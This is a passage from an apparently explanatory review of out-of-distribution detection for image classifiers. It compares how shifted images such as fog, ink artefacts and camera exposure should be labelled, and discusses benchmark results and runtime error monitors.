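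Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why flagging the shifted images is "not ideal". First, people don't behave this way. An annotator sorting pictures into dogs and cars, for example, would not mark a blurry dog as unknown. Second, a system usually withholds a prediction, or marks it as unreliable, once a detector flags the input, so needless flags cancel out whatever ability the classifier has to generalize.

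The comparison with human annotators is a good reason not to call the blurry dog *unknown*, but a weaker reason to withhold every warning, since an annotator might well say that the picture was too blurry to be sure of the breed. Whether flagging an input means losing a correct prediction depends on what the system does with the flag. If a car keeps tracking the pedestrian and slows down, it loses some time but still uses the correct prediction.

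### Training on varied images

The best near-OOD result in *OpenOOD v1.5* came from changing both the training and the score. Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its images so that it learns which changes don't affect the class. AugMix, one such method, blends several randomly distorted copies of each image. The SHE score compares the network's internal features for an image with stored patterns from the training classes.

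Without AugMix, SHE had a full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC of 61.21%, barely above the 60.79% for maximum softmax probability. AugMix raised SHE's score to 69.66%, but raised the score for maximum softmax probability only to 63.14%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that augmentation teaches a network to rely on features related to the content rather than accidental ones, but they did not test this explanation separately.

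The benefit did not extend to far-OOD images. SHE scored 83.04% on these without AugMix and 83.06% with it. Another augmentation method, RandAugment, lowered the score to 76.68%. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for this.

AugMix also made the classifier more accurate on the enlarged accepted group, from 54.35% to 57.46%. This matters for the argument about handling because recognition and detection improved together here, as Yang and colleagues would hope. However, the detector still ranks about three in ten pairs of images in the wrong order.

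### Results since 2023

Those figures are more than three years old. Detectors have since improved a great deal in the standard setting, but much less in the full-spectrum setting.

*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) directly addresses the confusion between content and style. Its method, SONA, uses an image generator to replace the object in each training photograph with something from another class while keeping much of the background. It then trains the network to give uncertain predictions on the altered pictures. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, SONA reached a near-OOD AUROC of 88.4% in the standard setting, well ahead of earlier methods, but this fell to 58.2% when the accepted group included shifted images. One likely reason is that the training includes many examples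 of new content in a familiar style, which the network should flag, but none of familiar content in a new style, which it should accept.

*AdaSCALE* (2025) instead measures how much a network's strongest internal signals change when the image is altered slightly. Across eight networks trained on ImageNet, its better variant averaged 80.2% on near-OOD images in the standard setting and 55.1% in the full-spectrum one. The 55.1% isn't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' figures, because this test adds another shifted set to the images a detector should accept and another difficult set to those it should flag.

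*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) has the widest recent comparison on the original test, with full-spectrum results for about 20 scores. Its own method, RAS, replaces a network's internal signals with the average signals from training, matched by rank, before computing a score. On ImageNet, RAS averaged 57.3% over the two near-OOD sets, below the 60.8% of the maximum softmax probability, which dates from 2016. ASH, which simplifies the internal signals by removing most of them, had the best average over all five OOD sets, at 76.3%, because of its results on the far-OOD sets. On near-OOD images it scored 60.5%, no better than the maximum softmax probability.

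| Test and network | Method | Standard near-OOD AUROC | Full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC | Source of full-spectrum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Maximum softmax | 76.0% | 60.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | Guglielmo and Masana |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SHE with AugMix | – | 69.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
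| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | Maximum softmax | 83.3% | 54.4% | Yoon and colleagues |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | SONA | 88.4% | 58.2% | Yoon and colleagues |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | Gram | 67.7% | 61.2% | Guglielmo and Masana |
| ImageNet with additional sets, eight networks | AdaSCALE | 80.2% | 55.1% | *AdaSCALE* |

GradNorm, which measures how much a network's weights would have to change in response to an image, was the best of the scores that Guglielmo and Masana applied to a conventionally trained ResNet-50. It is still seven points behind SHE with AugMix, which suggests that training on varied images has improved full-spectrum detection more than refining the score has.

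On ImageNet-200, Gram, a score based on correlations among a network's internal features, is one of the weakest methods in the standard setting, yet it beats SONA by three points in the full-spectrum one. A method's standard ranking is therefore a poor guide to its full-spectrum ranking. Scores also fall further on ImageNet-200, partly because ImageNet-R alone supplies 30,000 accepted images, against about 9,000 ordinary ones.

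### Vision-language models

All of these networks learned from one labelled dataset. A vision-language model such as CLIP instead learns to match hundreds of millions of images with their captions. To classify an image without further training ("zero-shot"), CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. CLIP's training data probably includes many sketches and photos of foggy streets, so an image that is shifted relative to ImageNet may not be shifted relative to that data.

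This makes CLIP a natural candidate for handling changed appearance. Its training data probably included moose too, but moose can still count as a new class, because in this setting a class is new if it isn't on the list of phrases.

In an early test by Zhang and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP did much better than a conventionally trained network of the same type on far-OOD images, in both the standard and full-spectrum settings, but the near-OOD results were inconclusive. DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels or captions, did better than the conventional network in every comparison after they fitted a simple classifier on top of it.

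*COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) combines three classifiers: a conventional one, zero-shot CLIP, and a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features. It averages their probabilities and uses the result to classify and to detect. Suppose the three classifiers give the pedestrian in fog a 55%, 90% and 75% probability of being a pedestrian. The average is 73%, which is fairly confident. For the moose, the conventional classifier might give 80% to "cyclist", the classifier on CLIP's features 65% to "car", and zero-shot CLIP no more than 40% to anything. The highest average is then likely to be under 50%. Averaging helps when the classifiers make different mistakes, but not when they all make the same one.

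In tests that include the full-spectrum version of ImageNet, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report better and more robust detection than either conventional or CLIP-based methods achieve alone. They also note that CLIP's accuracy drops sharply on images unlike typical captioned photographs, such as satellite images, so a model trained on the specific task is often still necessary.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) presents DART, a method that adapts while in use. It provisionally guesses which images in the first batch show new classes, then uses those guesses to find the direction in the model's features that separates known classes from new ones. With CLIP, DART beat the best earlier vision-language detector by 12.1 points of AUROC across all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at their strongest level, and by 2.5 points on clean images. This is encouraging for a camera that spends an hour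 in the same fog, but because DART learns from a batch, it may help less with the first foggy image.

Other recent work follows the same labelling rule with different test images. *ClusterMine* (2025) counts five shifted versions of ImageNet as in-distribution when testing CLIP. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does the same with ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead labels three shifted sets as OOD, and suggests that CLIP's strong generalization may make them harder to detect. On Yang and colleagues' view, that difficulty would be desirable.

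### Should a detector pass predictions that are wrong?

The ResNet-50 in *OpenOOD v1.5* correctly classifies only 54.35% of the enlarged accepted group. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all of these images, so it would let through wrong predictions on 45.65% of them.

The network is right on only about 35% of the shifted images, which is worse than this average suggests. It gets about 51,600 images right in total. About 34,300 of those are ordinary images (76.18% of 45,000), which leaves 17,300 correct answers for the 50,000 shifted images. The claim that rejecting a shifted image discards a correct answer is therefore false for about 65% of them.

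Defenders of full-spectrum detection can reply that a detector only has to determine whether the true class is on the model's list, and that recognizing the class is up to the classifier. Zhang and colleagues define an ideal system as one that does both. A system with perfect detection and 54% accuracy would not meet that definition, and the remedy would be a better classifier. Even without any shift, a perfect detector in the standard setting would pass about 10,700 wrong predictions on ordinary images, and hardly anyone calls an ordinary photograph of a terrier out-of-distribution because the network named the wrong breed.

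This is a good defence of full-spectrum detection as a research task. The task separates two abilities that engineers may want to improve by different means, and it gives a detector no credit for flagging images that a better classifier would recognize. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues accept shifted images because the classifier "should be able to classify them", so they report accuracy alongside detection and criticize earlier work on CLIP for leaving accuracy out.

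The case for handling is weak for a vehicle whose only warning is the OOD flag. Somebody has to decide what happens to that vehicle's wrong predictions until the better classifier is available. Flagging every shifted image in the benchmark would stop about 32,700 wrong answers and discard about 17,300 correct ones. If flags have no other drawback, this is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as losing a correct one.

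These figures shouldn't be applied directly to driving. ImageNet's classes include more than 100 breeds of dog, so many of its errors are mild, and most of the shifted images are renditions rather than photographs taken in bad weather. Suppose a network that only has to tell pedestrians, cyclists and cars apart is right on 95% of images in thin mist. Flagging 1,000 of these images would discard 950 correct answers to stop 50 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as losing a correct one. Missing a pedestrian may well do that much harm, but a flag that goes off throughout every misty morning causes problems too. The case for handling grows stronger as the model becomes more accurate in the changed conditions. A label that depends only on the class doesn't reflect that accuracy, unlike one based on the model's errors.

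## The case for flagging changed appearance

Models often become less accurate when the appearance of their inputs changes, and engineers rarely know in advance by how much. This weakens the case for handling such inputs, which relies on the model staying accurate. Some changes also remove evidence that any model would need. Researchers who favor flagging these inputs add that a needless warning usually does less harm than an unnoticed error.

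The broadest version of this position treats every change of appearance as OOD. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a successor to the ODIN detector, took this approach. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024), the purpose was to make detectors work for changes other than new classes. Taken literally, this position means a car trained on daytime images should flag every street at night, however well its model performs in the dark. Later defenders of flagging take a narrower position, and many of them work on medical images.

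### Why medicine favours flagging

A model that reads scans can fail without warning, giving a confident diagnosis for an image unlike any it was trained on. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, argue that a trustworthy model should be able to output "I don't know" and pass the case to a human expert. They list seven things that can differ from the training images: the imaging method, the part of the body, the angle of view, the image quality, the hospital's procedures for taking and processing images, the disease or structure shown, and the group of patients. A new disease is a new class by any definition, and Yang and colleagues' COVID benchmark also treats a different imaging method or body part as new content. The other four can change only how the image looks, so that the correct label is still one the model can give.

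Hong and colleagues count a child's chest X-ray as out-of-distribution for a model trained on adults. An infant's heart normally fills more of the chest than an adult's, so a model that learned to diagnose enlarged hearts from adults could wrongly diagnose one in a healthy infant. "Enlarged heart" is still a trained class, so under the class rule a detector should accept this X-ray, even though the relation between image and label has changed.

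Flags are also relatively easy to handle in a hospital, where a radiologist is usually available and most scans can wait an hour. A car approaching a pedestrian has no expert to consult, so its flag has to trigger something else, such as braking. Even in medicine, the argument has limits. Hong and colleagues endorse the view that a shift should count only if it affects a factor that matters to the task. For example, a new background matters to a model that classifies scenes, but not to one that names the object in the foreground.

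### A reply to the full-spectrum view

Anthony and colleagues respond to Yang and colleagues by arguing that a change of appearance can make a task ill-posed without adding a new class, because it can hide or distort what a clinician would need to see. They would flag such an input even if the model's prediction were confident and correct, because people have no reason to trust a prediction that is right by coincidence.

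Their working definition of covariate OOD relies on examples, and covers images from the same source as the training data that contain a naturally occurring artefact the model has never seen, such as ink on the skin. They set no numerical boundary because they think fixing one in advance would require a perfect detector. They also separate these artefacts from changes of scanner or hospital, which a computer can identify from the information stored with the image. This avoids the earlier problem of the hospital with a new X-ray machine.

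The definition still depends on which classes the model predicts. Ink on skin counts as covariate shift in the study because it doesn't change whether the lesion underneath is malignant or benign, but ink on a metal nut counts as semantic shift because that model classifies types of defect and ink is a new type.

### The invisible gorilla

In their main experiment, Anthony and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. The training set had about 25,000 photographs, none with ink, rulers or colour charts (coloured patches that appear beside the lesion in some pictures). A detector then had to accept clean photographs and flag those with ink or a chart. The researchers sorted the ink and charts by colour. Red ink resembles the average lesion, which is reddish brown, but green, purple and black ink do not.

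The less familiar colours were harder to detect, the opposite of what one would expect. The Mahalanobis score, a detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. Anthony and colleagues call this the invisible gorilla effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.

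Researchers tested 40 detection methods, in 3,795 configurations, on seven benchmarks that included skin photographs, chest X-rays, pills and metal nuts. On the real skin photographs, methods that use a network's internal features lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the artefact had a dissimilar colour, compared with 1.5 points for methods that mainly use the network's output. Only one of the 40 methods avoided a drop on all three skin tests.

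Purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. These losses are a good reason to flag such inputs, but the detectors were worse at flagging these two colours than red.

The size of the effect is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Only 22 photographs contain red ink alone, so a single image makes up 4.5% of that group. Anthony and colleagues trained 25 networks, which measures variation between networks but doesn't add photographs. The colour charts provide a larger test, with 947 images in similar colours and 1,186 in dissimilar ones, and the gap there can be much smaller. KNN, which scores an image by its distance from the nearest training images, had an AUROC of 85.6% for red ink and 70.1% for the other inks, but 91.3% for charts in similar colours and 90.6% for those in dissimilar ones.

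They also digitally repainted the charts to check that colour was the cause. Painting the red, orange and yellow charts black lowered KNN's AUROC from 91.3% to 85.9%, as expected. Painting the other charts the colour of a lesion should have raised the AUROC, but it fell slightly, from 90.6% to 89.0%. CoP, another feature-based detector, responded as expected in both directions.

The chest X-rays offer cleaner evidence that detection depends on which features the model is trained to use. Hearts appear bright in X-rays. With a network trained to recognize enlarged hearts, small bright squares pasted onto the image were easier to detect than dark ones, by 6.3 points on average. The researchers then darkened the hearts in all the training images and trained new networks, and dark squares became easier to detect by 4.3 points.

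### Why a larger change can get a lower score

The proposed explanation concerns how the Mahalanobis score measures distance. In simplified form, it is

$$D^2 = \sum_k \frac{d_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $d_k$ is how far the image's features lie from the training average in direction $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is how much the training images themselves vary in that direction. Dividing by $\lambda_k$ is usually sensible, because a deviation is less surprising where ordinary images already differ a lot.

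Suppose black ink shifts the features by 6 units in a direction with variance 9, which adds $36/9 = 4$ to the score. If red ink shifts them by only 2 units, but in a direction with variance 0.25, it adds $4/0.25 = 16$, so the smaller change looks four times as suspicious.

Anthony and colleagues suggest that differences in artefact colour mostly lie along high-variance directions, so the score discounts them. They measured how well each direction separated similar from dissimilar ink, and found that this had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the direction's variance. They then used the colour charts to identify the five most colour-sensitive directions, removed those directions, and tested the detectors on ink. The gap narrowed for several feature-based methods, which supports the explanation.

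The variance of the classifier's features probably doesn't fully explain the drop, though, because Deep SVDD, a detector trained separately from the classifier, showed a similar one. Randomly changing colours during training was an unreliable remedy. A strong version lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points and made some detectors worse on red ink.

All these scores also call for caution because, for each kind of artefact, the researchers reported whichever configuration worked best. With some choices of network layer, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. A hospital would have to choose the layer before knowing what its doctors might draw on a patient, so it should expect worse scores than the published ones.

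### What light and camera settings do to accuracy

Light and exposure are a more general problem than ink because they affect every camera. Baek and colleagues built the ImageNet-ES dataset to measure their effects physically. In a dark room, they displayed 2,000 photographs on a large screen and photographed them again with the ceiling lamps on or off, varying the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. This produced 202,000 images of familiar classes.

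| Network | Original photographs | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Accuracy fell for every network, by amounts that would have been hard to guess. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 classified 79% of images correctly under the best group of settings and 4.5% under the worst. How clear a picture looked to a person was a poor guide to whether the prediction would be right, because some settings that produced clear pictures led to bad predictions and some that produced washed-out pictures led to good ones.

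Tests with artificial distortions were also a poor guide to how a network would perform with a real camera. Adding AugMix and another strong augmentation method to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-ES, which was captured with a real camera, from 50.4% to 49.1%.

However, some of the loss may come from photographing a photograph. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues, 2026) examined ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a successor dataset that uses printed pictures instead of a screen. On 20 of its pictures, a set of networks averaged 28% accuracy under automatic exposure. When Yuan and colleagues printed and photographed the same pictures in four set-ups of their own, the average ranged from 54% to 88%, with larger prints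 giving the best results. They did not test the original ImageNet-ES, but its figures for automatic exposure deserve similar caution. The variation between manual settings is more convincing, since those images all show the same screen.

### What the camera tests imply for labels

Baek and colleagues found that OOD scores for ImageNet-ES images range from those typical of ordinary photographs to those typical of new classes, so labelling all of the images "accept" or all of them "flag" guarantees many detection errors. They prefer to label each image by whether the model classifies it correctly.

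Flagging everything also discards many more correct answers with some networks than with others. The test set has 54,000 images with manual settings. Flagging them all would discard about 27,100 correct answers from ResNet-50 and stop 26,900 wrong ones. With DINOv2-g, it would discard about 43,000 correct answers and stop 11,000 wrong ones. A warning that is worthwhile for one network may therefore be mostly a nuisance for another, even on the same images.

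A follow-up, *ImageNet-sES* (Kim, Baek and Kim, 2026), trained classifiers to handle the same camera effects. It used real ImageNet-ES images to train an image generator for each of 128 combinations of light and camera settings. The generators produced 102,400 artificial versions of ordinary photographs, each with the original photograph's label. Replacing half of a small training set with these images raised ResNet-50's accuracy on unseen camera settings by 4.1 to 5.1 points, compared with 4.3 to 5.8 points for real images.

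This is evidence for handling, but the training procedure also gives some support to flagging. Like Baek and colleagues, Kim and colleagues removed severely distorted images before training. Even researchers who want a network to handle bad exposure do not expect it to learn from a picture in which nobody can identify the object.

### Can detectors find the changes?

Flagging changed appearance is only useful if a detector can do it reliably enough to act on. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can. They labelled ordinary ImageNet photographs "accept" and four shifted sets "flag". Most of their 14 standard out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors were post-hoc, meaning they compute a score from a finished classifier without retraining it. For comparison, they included DisCoPatch,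 which learns from labelled examples of shifted images.

| Shifted images | AUROC of the standard detectors | AUROC of DisCoPatch |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | Mostly 54–59% | 90.6% |
| GenImage (AI-generated pictures) | Mostly 55–60% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet-C (artificial corruptions) | Mostly 74–76% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 64–87% | 72.0% |

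The standard detectors did little better than guessing on the two sets closest to ordinary photographs. Generalized ODIN was among the weakest, at 54% on ImageNet-V2 and 69% on the corruptions, although it was originally meant to cover such changes.

If the scores of ordinary and shifted images follow bell curves of equal width, even a detector with an AUROC of 75% flags only about 25% of shifted images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A detector with an AUROC of 58% flags about 9% at the same false-alarm rate.

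A detector that misses ImageNet-V2 has not necessarily failed, since the dataset's photographs differ so little from the originals. But detectors can also miss harmful changes. Gabetni and colleagues define a small shift by its distance from the training images in a network's features, which may not match its effect on accuracy. For example, purple ink that covers only a small part of a photograph can cause many wrong diagnoses.

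ImageNet-ES contains a more worrying example. ViM, which combines a network's features with its output, was the best of five detectors at finding new classes. But under camera settings where the classifier's accuracy approached zero, ViM scored the images as increasingly familiar, so it would have accepted many that the classifier got wrong. Maximum softmax probability, a much older method, followed accuracy more closely.

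Gabetni and colleagues obtained far better results with their method, S-PUNA. It takes a set of ordinary images and an unlabelled mixture of ordinary and shifted ones, then gradually sorts the mixture by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours. When half of the mixture was shifted, its average AUROC was about 98%. To reach that score, S-PUNA needs a sample of the shift it is meant to detect. After learning from artificial corruptions, it averaged only 64% on the other three kinds of change. An operator whose cars have already recorded a week of fog could use such a method, but it would protect much less against a condition that nobody has recorded.

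### Who decides what counts as reliable?

Defenders of flagging can answer the objection about discarded answers by saying that they do not want to flag everything. Anthony and colleagues describe a continuum of appearance changes, from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible. They want to flag inputs outside the model's "reliable operating conditions", and they cite the loss of accuracy under ink as evidence that their artefacts fall outside those conditions. Under this standard, a system could accept a scene in thin mist but flag one in dense fog.

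That is a much more defensible position than Generalized ODIN's, but it doesn't specify how much accuracy a model can lose before it counts as unreliable. A 20-point loss seems serious for a cancer test. Whether a 2-point loss should trigger a flag depends on how much of a burden the flag creates, which is greater where patients wait six months to see a specialist than in a clinic with a dermatologist next door. The developer can measure the loss, but the clinic and its patients bear the consequences, and a developer may be reluctant to set a threshold that makes the product look unreliable. Anthony and colleagues note that US and European regulatory guidance calls for systems to deal with OOD inputs, but such a general requirement doesn't define how much accuracy a model may lose first.

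A boundary based on conditions also treats different images alike. Suppose a classifier is right on 85% of clean photographs and 65% of those with purple ink. For every 100 photographs with ink, flagging them all would stop 35 errors but discard 65 correct answers, including cases where the ink sits in a corner and the lesion is fully visible. A boundary based on whether the model is right about each photograph would keep those 65 answers.

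But that would also keep answers that were right by luck. In the earlier example of dense fog, "no pedestrian" is the right answer for most of the plain grey images. A detector that passed only the correct answers would score perfectly, but no detector could do this from the image alone, because images with a hidden pedestrian look the same as empty ones.

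## Labelling each input by whether the deployed model gets it right

Under the third position, researchers label each test image separately instead of judging a whole group by its conditions. They run the deployed model on the image and compare its answer with the true label. The detector should accept the image if the two agree and flag it otherwise. One research team proposed this in 2022 to make safety monitors more useful, and another proposed it in 2023 to settle the dispute over shifted images.

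### One rule for every kind of input

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, write the rule as a label $z$ for each input $x$, where $f$ is the deployed classifier and $y$ is the true class:

$$z = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ -1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \end{cases}$$

A detector should accept inputs labelled +1 and flag those labelled −1. The moose always gets −1, because its true class is not one the classifier can output. The pedestrian in fog can get either label. A pedestrian on a clear day can too, and gets −1 if the model classifies her as a cyclist.

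Averly and Chao show that the two older positions follow from this rule if one makes an extreme assumption about the classifier:

- If the classifier is right about every ordinary image and every shifted one, only new classes get −1. This is the full-spectrum rule of Yang and colleagues.
- If it is right about every ordinary image and wrong about every shifted one, all shifted images get −1 as well. This is the rule behind Generalized ODIN.

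The dispute about fog then becomes a question about how well a particular classifier copes with fog, which engineers can measure.

### Why accepting everything and flagging everything both fail

Averly and Chao tested two classifiers, a standard ResNet-50 and CLIP's version of it, on four shifted datasets. Their detector used the maximum softmax probability, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images.

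| Shifted images | ResNet-50: classified correctly | ResNet-50: accepted | CLIP-ResNet-50: classified correctly | CLIP-ResNet-50: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool a network) | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

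On ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 gets 36 of every 100 images right and CLIP gets 61. Flagging every image would discard those right answers, while accepting every image would let through 64 wrong answers with ResNet-50 and 39 with CLIP.

Flagging everything is also hard. If the aim is to reject all of ImageNet-R, the detector wrongly accepts 71.6% of it with ResNet-50 and 92.3% with CLIP. The more accurately a classifier labels drawings, the less unusual their confidence-based scores are. A larger CLIP model classified 87.7% of ImageNet-R correctly, and the detector accepted 96.1% of the images.

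Labelling the images by correctness shows that the detector accepts many that the classifier gets wrong, but it doesn't make the detector catch them. With ResNet-50, the detector accepts 71.6% of the images. At most 36.2% of all the images are both accepted and classified correctly, so at least 35.4% are accepted errors, which is more than half of ResNet-50's errors on the set. The same subtraction for CLIP gives at least 31.7%. CLIP makes fewer mistakes, but at this threshold the detector misses at least four-fifths of them.

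### Why the oldest score did best

Averly and Chao compared five scores. The maximum softmax probability let through the fewest errors on ordinary images with every classifier they tried, and it was generally the best at separating right from wrong answers on shifted images. For images from new classes, no score was consistently best.

A small example suggests why. The clear-day pedestrian from the first section had logits of 5, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and car, and a top probability of 98%. Suppose an image of someone pushing a bicycle has logits of 10, 9.8 and 0. The network responds strongly and about equally to pedestrian and cyclist, so the top probability is only 55%.

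Two of the newer scores rank these images in the opposite order. The maximum logit is 5 for the first image and 10 for the second. The energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, is about 5.0 for the first and 10.6 for the second. By both scores, the second image, which shows the person with the bicycle, is the more familiar input. In a sense that is correct, since it shows objects the network was trained to recognize, but its label is also more likely to be wrong.

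According to *TrustLoRA* (Zhu and Zhang, 2025), the best possible rule for catching errors among known classes rejects inputs whose most likely class has a low probability. The best rule for catching new classes compares how common an input is inside and outside the training distribution. These quantities differ, so changing a score to do better on one task may well make it worse on the other.

Averly and Chao also report that errors on shifted images become easier to detect as the classifier becomes more accurate. They measured detection by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of accepted images that the classifier gets right and the share of correctly classified images that the detector accepts. This makes their evidence weaker than it looks, because F1 can rise with accuracy even if detection doesn't improve. A detector that accepted all of ImageNet-R would have an F1 of 53% with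 ResNet-50 and 75% with CLIP, since CLIP is right more often. On ordinary images they used the share of errors accepted, which doesn't have this flaw, and mostly found the same trend. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, which was more accurate than many of the other networks but made errors that were harder to detect.

### Model scope

Guérin and colleagues came to the same rule from the engineering of runtime monitors, the components that watch a model in operation and can reject its output. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

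$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

$\Omega(x)$ is the true answer for $x$. An input is out-of-model-scope if the model's answer differs from $\Omega(x)$, and a perfect monitor would reject exactly those inputs. On this account, OOD detection is a substitute for error detection. Engineers look for unfamiliar inputs because they expect the model to make errors on them.

To show how poorly defined "unfamiliar" is, Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by increasing factors and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34:

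| Brightness factor | 1 (original) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.7% | 80.4% | 55.2% | 37.9% |

These numbers don't show where in-distribution should end. A detector that flags everything from factor 2 upwards discards about 80 correct answers at that level to stop 20 wrong ones. Human judgement doesn't settle the question either, since it is hard to say whether some of the brightest images should still be labelled "dog".

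Their main experiment measured how much safety a perfect OOD detector would provide. They paired each of three image datasets with nine OOD sets and two networks, which gave 54 scenarios. No perfect detector exists, so they simulated one using the benchmark's own labels and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught.

When the OOD images showed new classes, a perfect OOD detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. It missed the errors on ordinary images, which it accepts by definition. It rejected no correct predictions, because a classifier can't be right about a class it doesn't know. When the OOD images instead had changes in brightness, blur, pixelation or adversarial changes, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

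The classifier makes 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary images and 4,480 on the same images at brightness factor 3. A perfect OOD detector flags all the shifted images, so it catches 88% of all errors, but 5,520 of its 10,000 flags are on images the classifier gets right. At factor 2, it catches only 76% of the errors, and 8,040 of the flags are needless. Unfamiliarity is the worst proxy for error when the shift is mild, and mild shifts are presumably also the most common on the road.

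The definition also suggests building a monitor without the training images that the model misclassifies. Many monitors learn what normal inputs look like from the training images, but the ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its own 50,000. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out, one monitor caught slightly more errors, 77% on average instead of 75%, and the share of its flags that were justified stayed at 68%.

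In 2026, Dario and colleagues adopted model scope with two restrictions. They include only inputs within the conditions the system was designed for, so a monitor gets no credit for accepting an input outside those conditions, even if the network gets it right. They also reserve "OOD monitor" for components that use only the input or other data about the scene. They call a component that uses the network's internal signals or output an out-of-model-scope monitor, and would always judge it by the network's errors. Most published OOD scores, including the maximum softmax probability, would change category under this scheme.

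### The labels change with every update

The labels for ImageNet-A depend heavily on the model. ResNet-50 gets every photograph wrong, so all of them are labelled −1. The largest CLIP model that Averly and Chao tested gets 70.7% right, so most of the same photographs are labelled +1 for that model. A manufacturer that updates the model in its cars every month would have a new set of labels after each update.

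Engineers can relabel the inputs for a new model without annotating the images again. They run the model on the old test images and compare its answers with the existing classes. A label that stayed the same while the model improved would be useless for deciding which of the new model's answers to trust.

The more serious problem is that monitors become hard to compare. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a test set and its monitor catches 80. After an update, the model makes only 30 errors, mostly on difficult images, and the monitor catches 15. The detection rate has dropped from 80% to 50%, but the errors that reach the rest of the vehicle have also dropped, from 20 to 15. Someone who looked only at the detection rate would think the update had made the car less safe.

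### Answers that are right by luck

Anthony and colleagues' objection to answers that are right by coincidence applies here, because flagging such an answer counts as a false alarm under error-based labels.

This objection is weak against the ImageNet results but strong in the medical setting that prompted it, because lucky guesses are more common when there are fewer classes. A blind guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is right about once in 1,000 tries, so luck hardly affects the labels. If "malignant" and "benign" are equally common, a blind guess between them is right half the time, so half of the photographs in which ink hides the whole lesion would carry the label "accept".

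Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, redefine an out-of-model-scope input as one in which the network has not found the features it needs for the task, regardless of its answer. Their network locates the corners of a runway in a camera image. They broke its internal signals down into 512 recurring components and sorted these by how evenly they appeared across four sources of runway images. They classed components that were about equally active in all four, such as those that respond to runway edges, as content and the rest as style.

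A simple classifier then predicted from the active components whether an image showed a runway. It used only 34 of the 512 components, mostly content ones, and reached an AUROC of 96%.

This is a promising way to check the basis for an answer, but the experiment doesn't test whether it catches answers that are right by luck. In the images without a runway, all four corners lay outside the frame. The network can only output points inside an image, so all its answers for these images were wrong, and error-based labels would have flagged the same images. A harder test would use runways in dense fog, where some predictions land close to the corners by chance. The new definition also misses cases where a network finds all the right features and still puts a corner in the wrong place.

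*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) takes the opposite view from Guérin and colleagues. It argues that a detector should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, and that many popular methods rely on convenient substitutes for this. Such an estimate would help engineers decide which images to collect next, or warn them before errors begin. But the 54 scenarios are a good reason not to use it to choose which predictions a vehicle discards, since even perfect estimates would keep some wrong predictions and discard some correct ones.

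### Nobody knows the right answer at run time

Dario and colleagues call the definition of model scope "purely theoretical" because applying it to every possible input would require the true answer for each one, and a car that already had those answers would not need the model.

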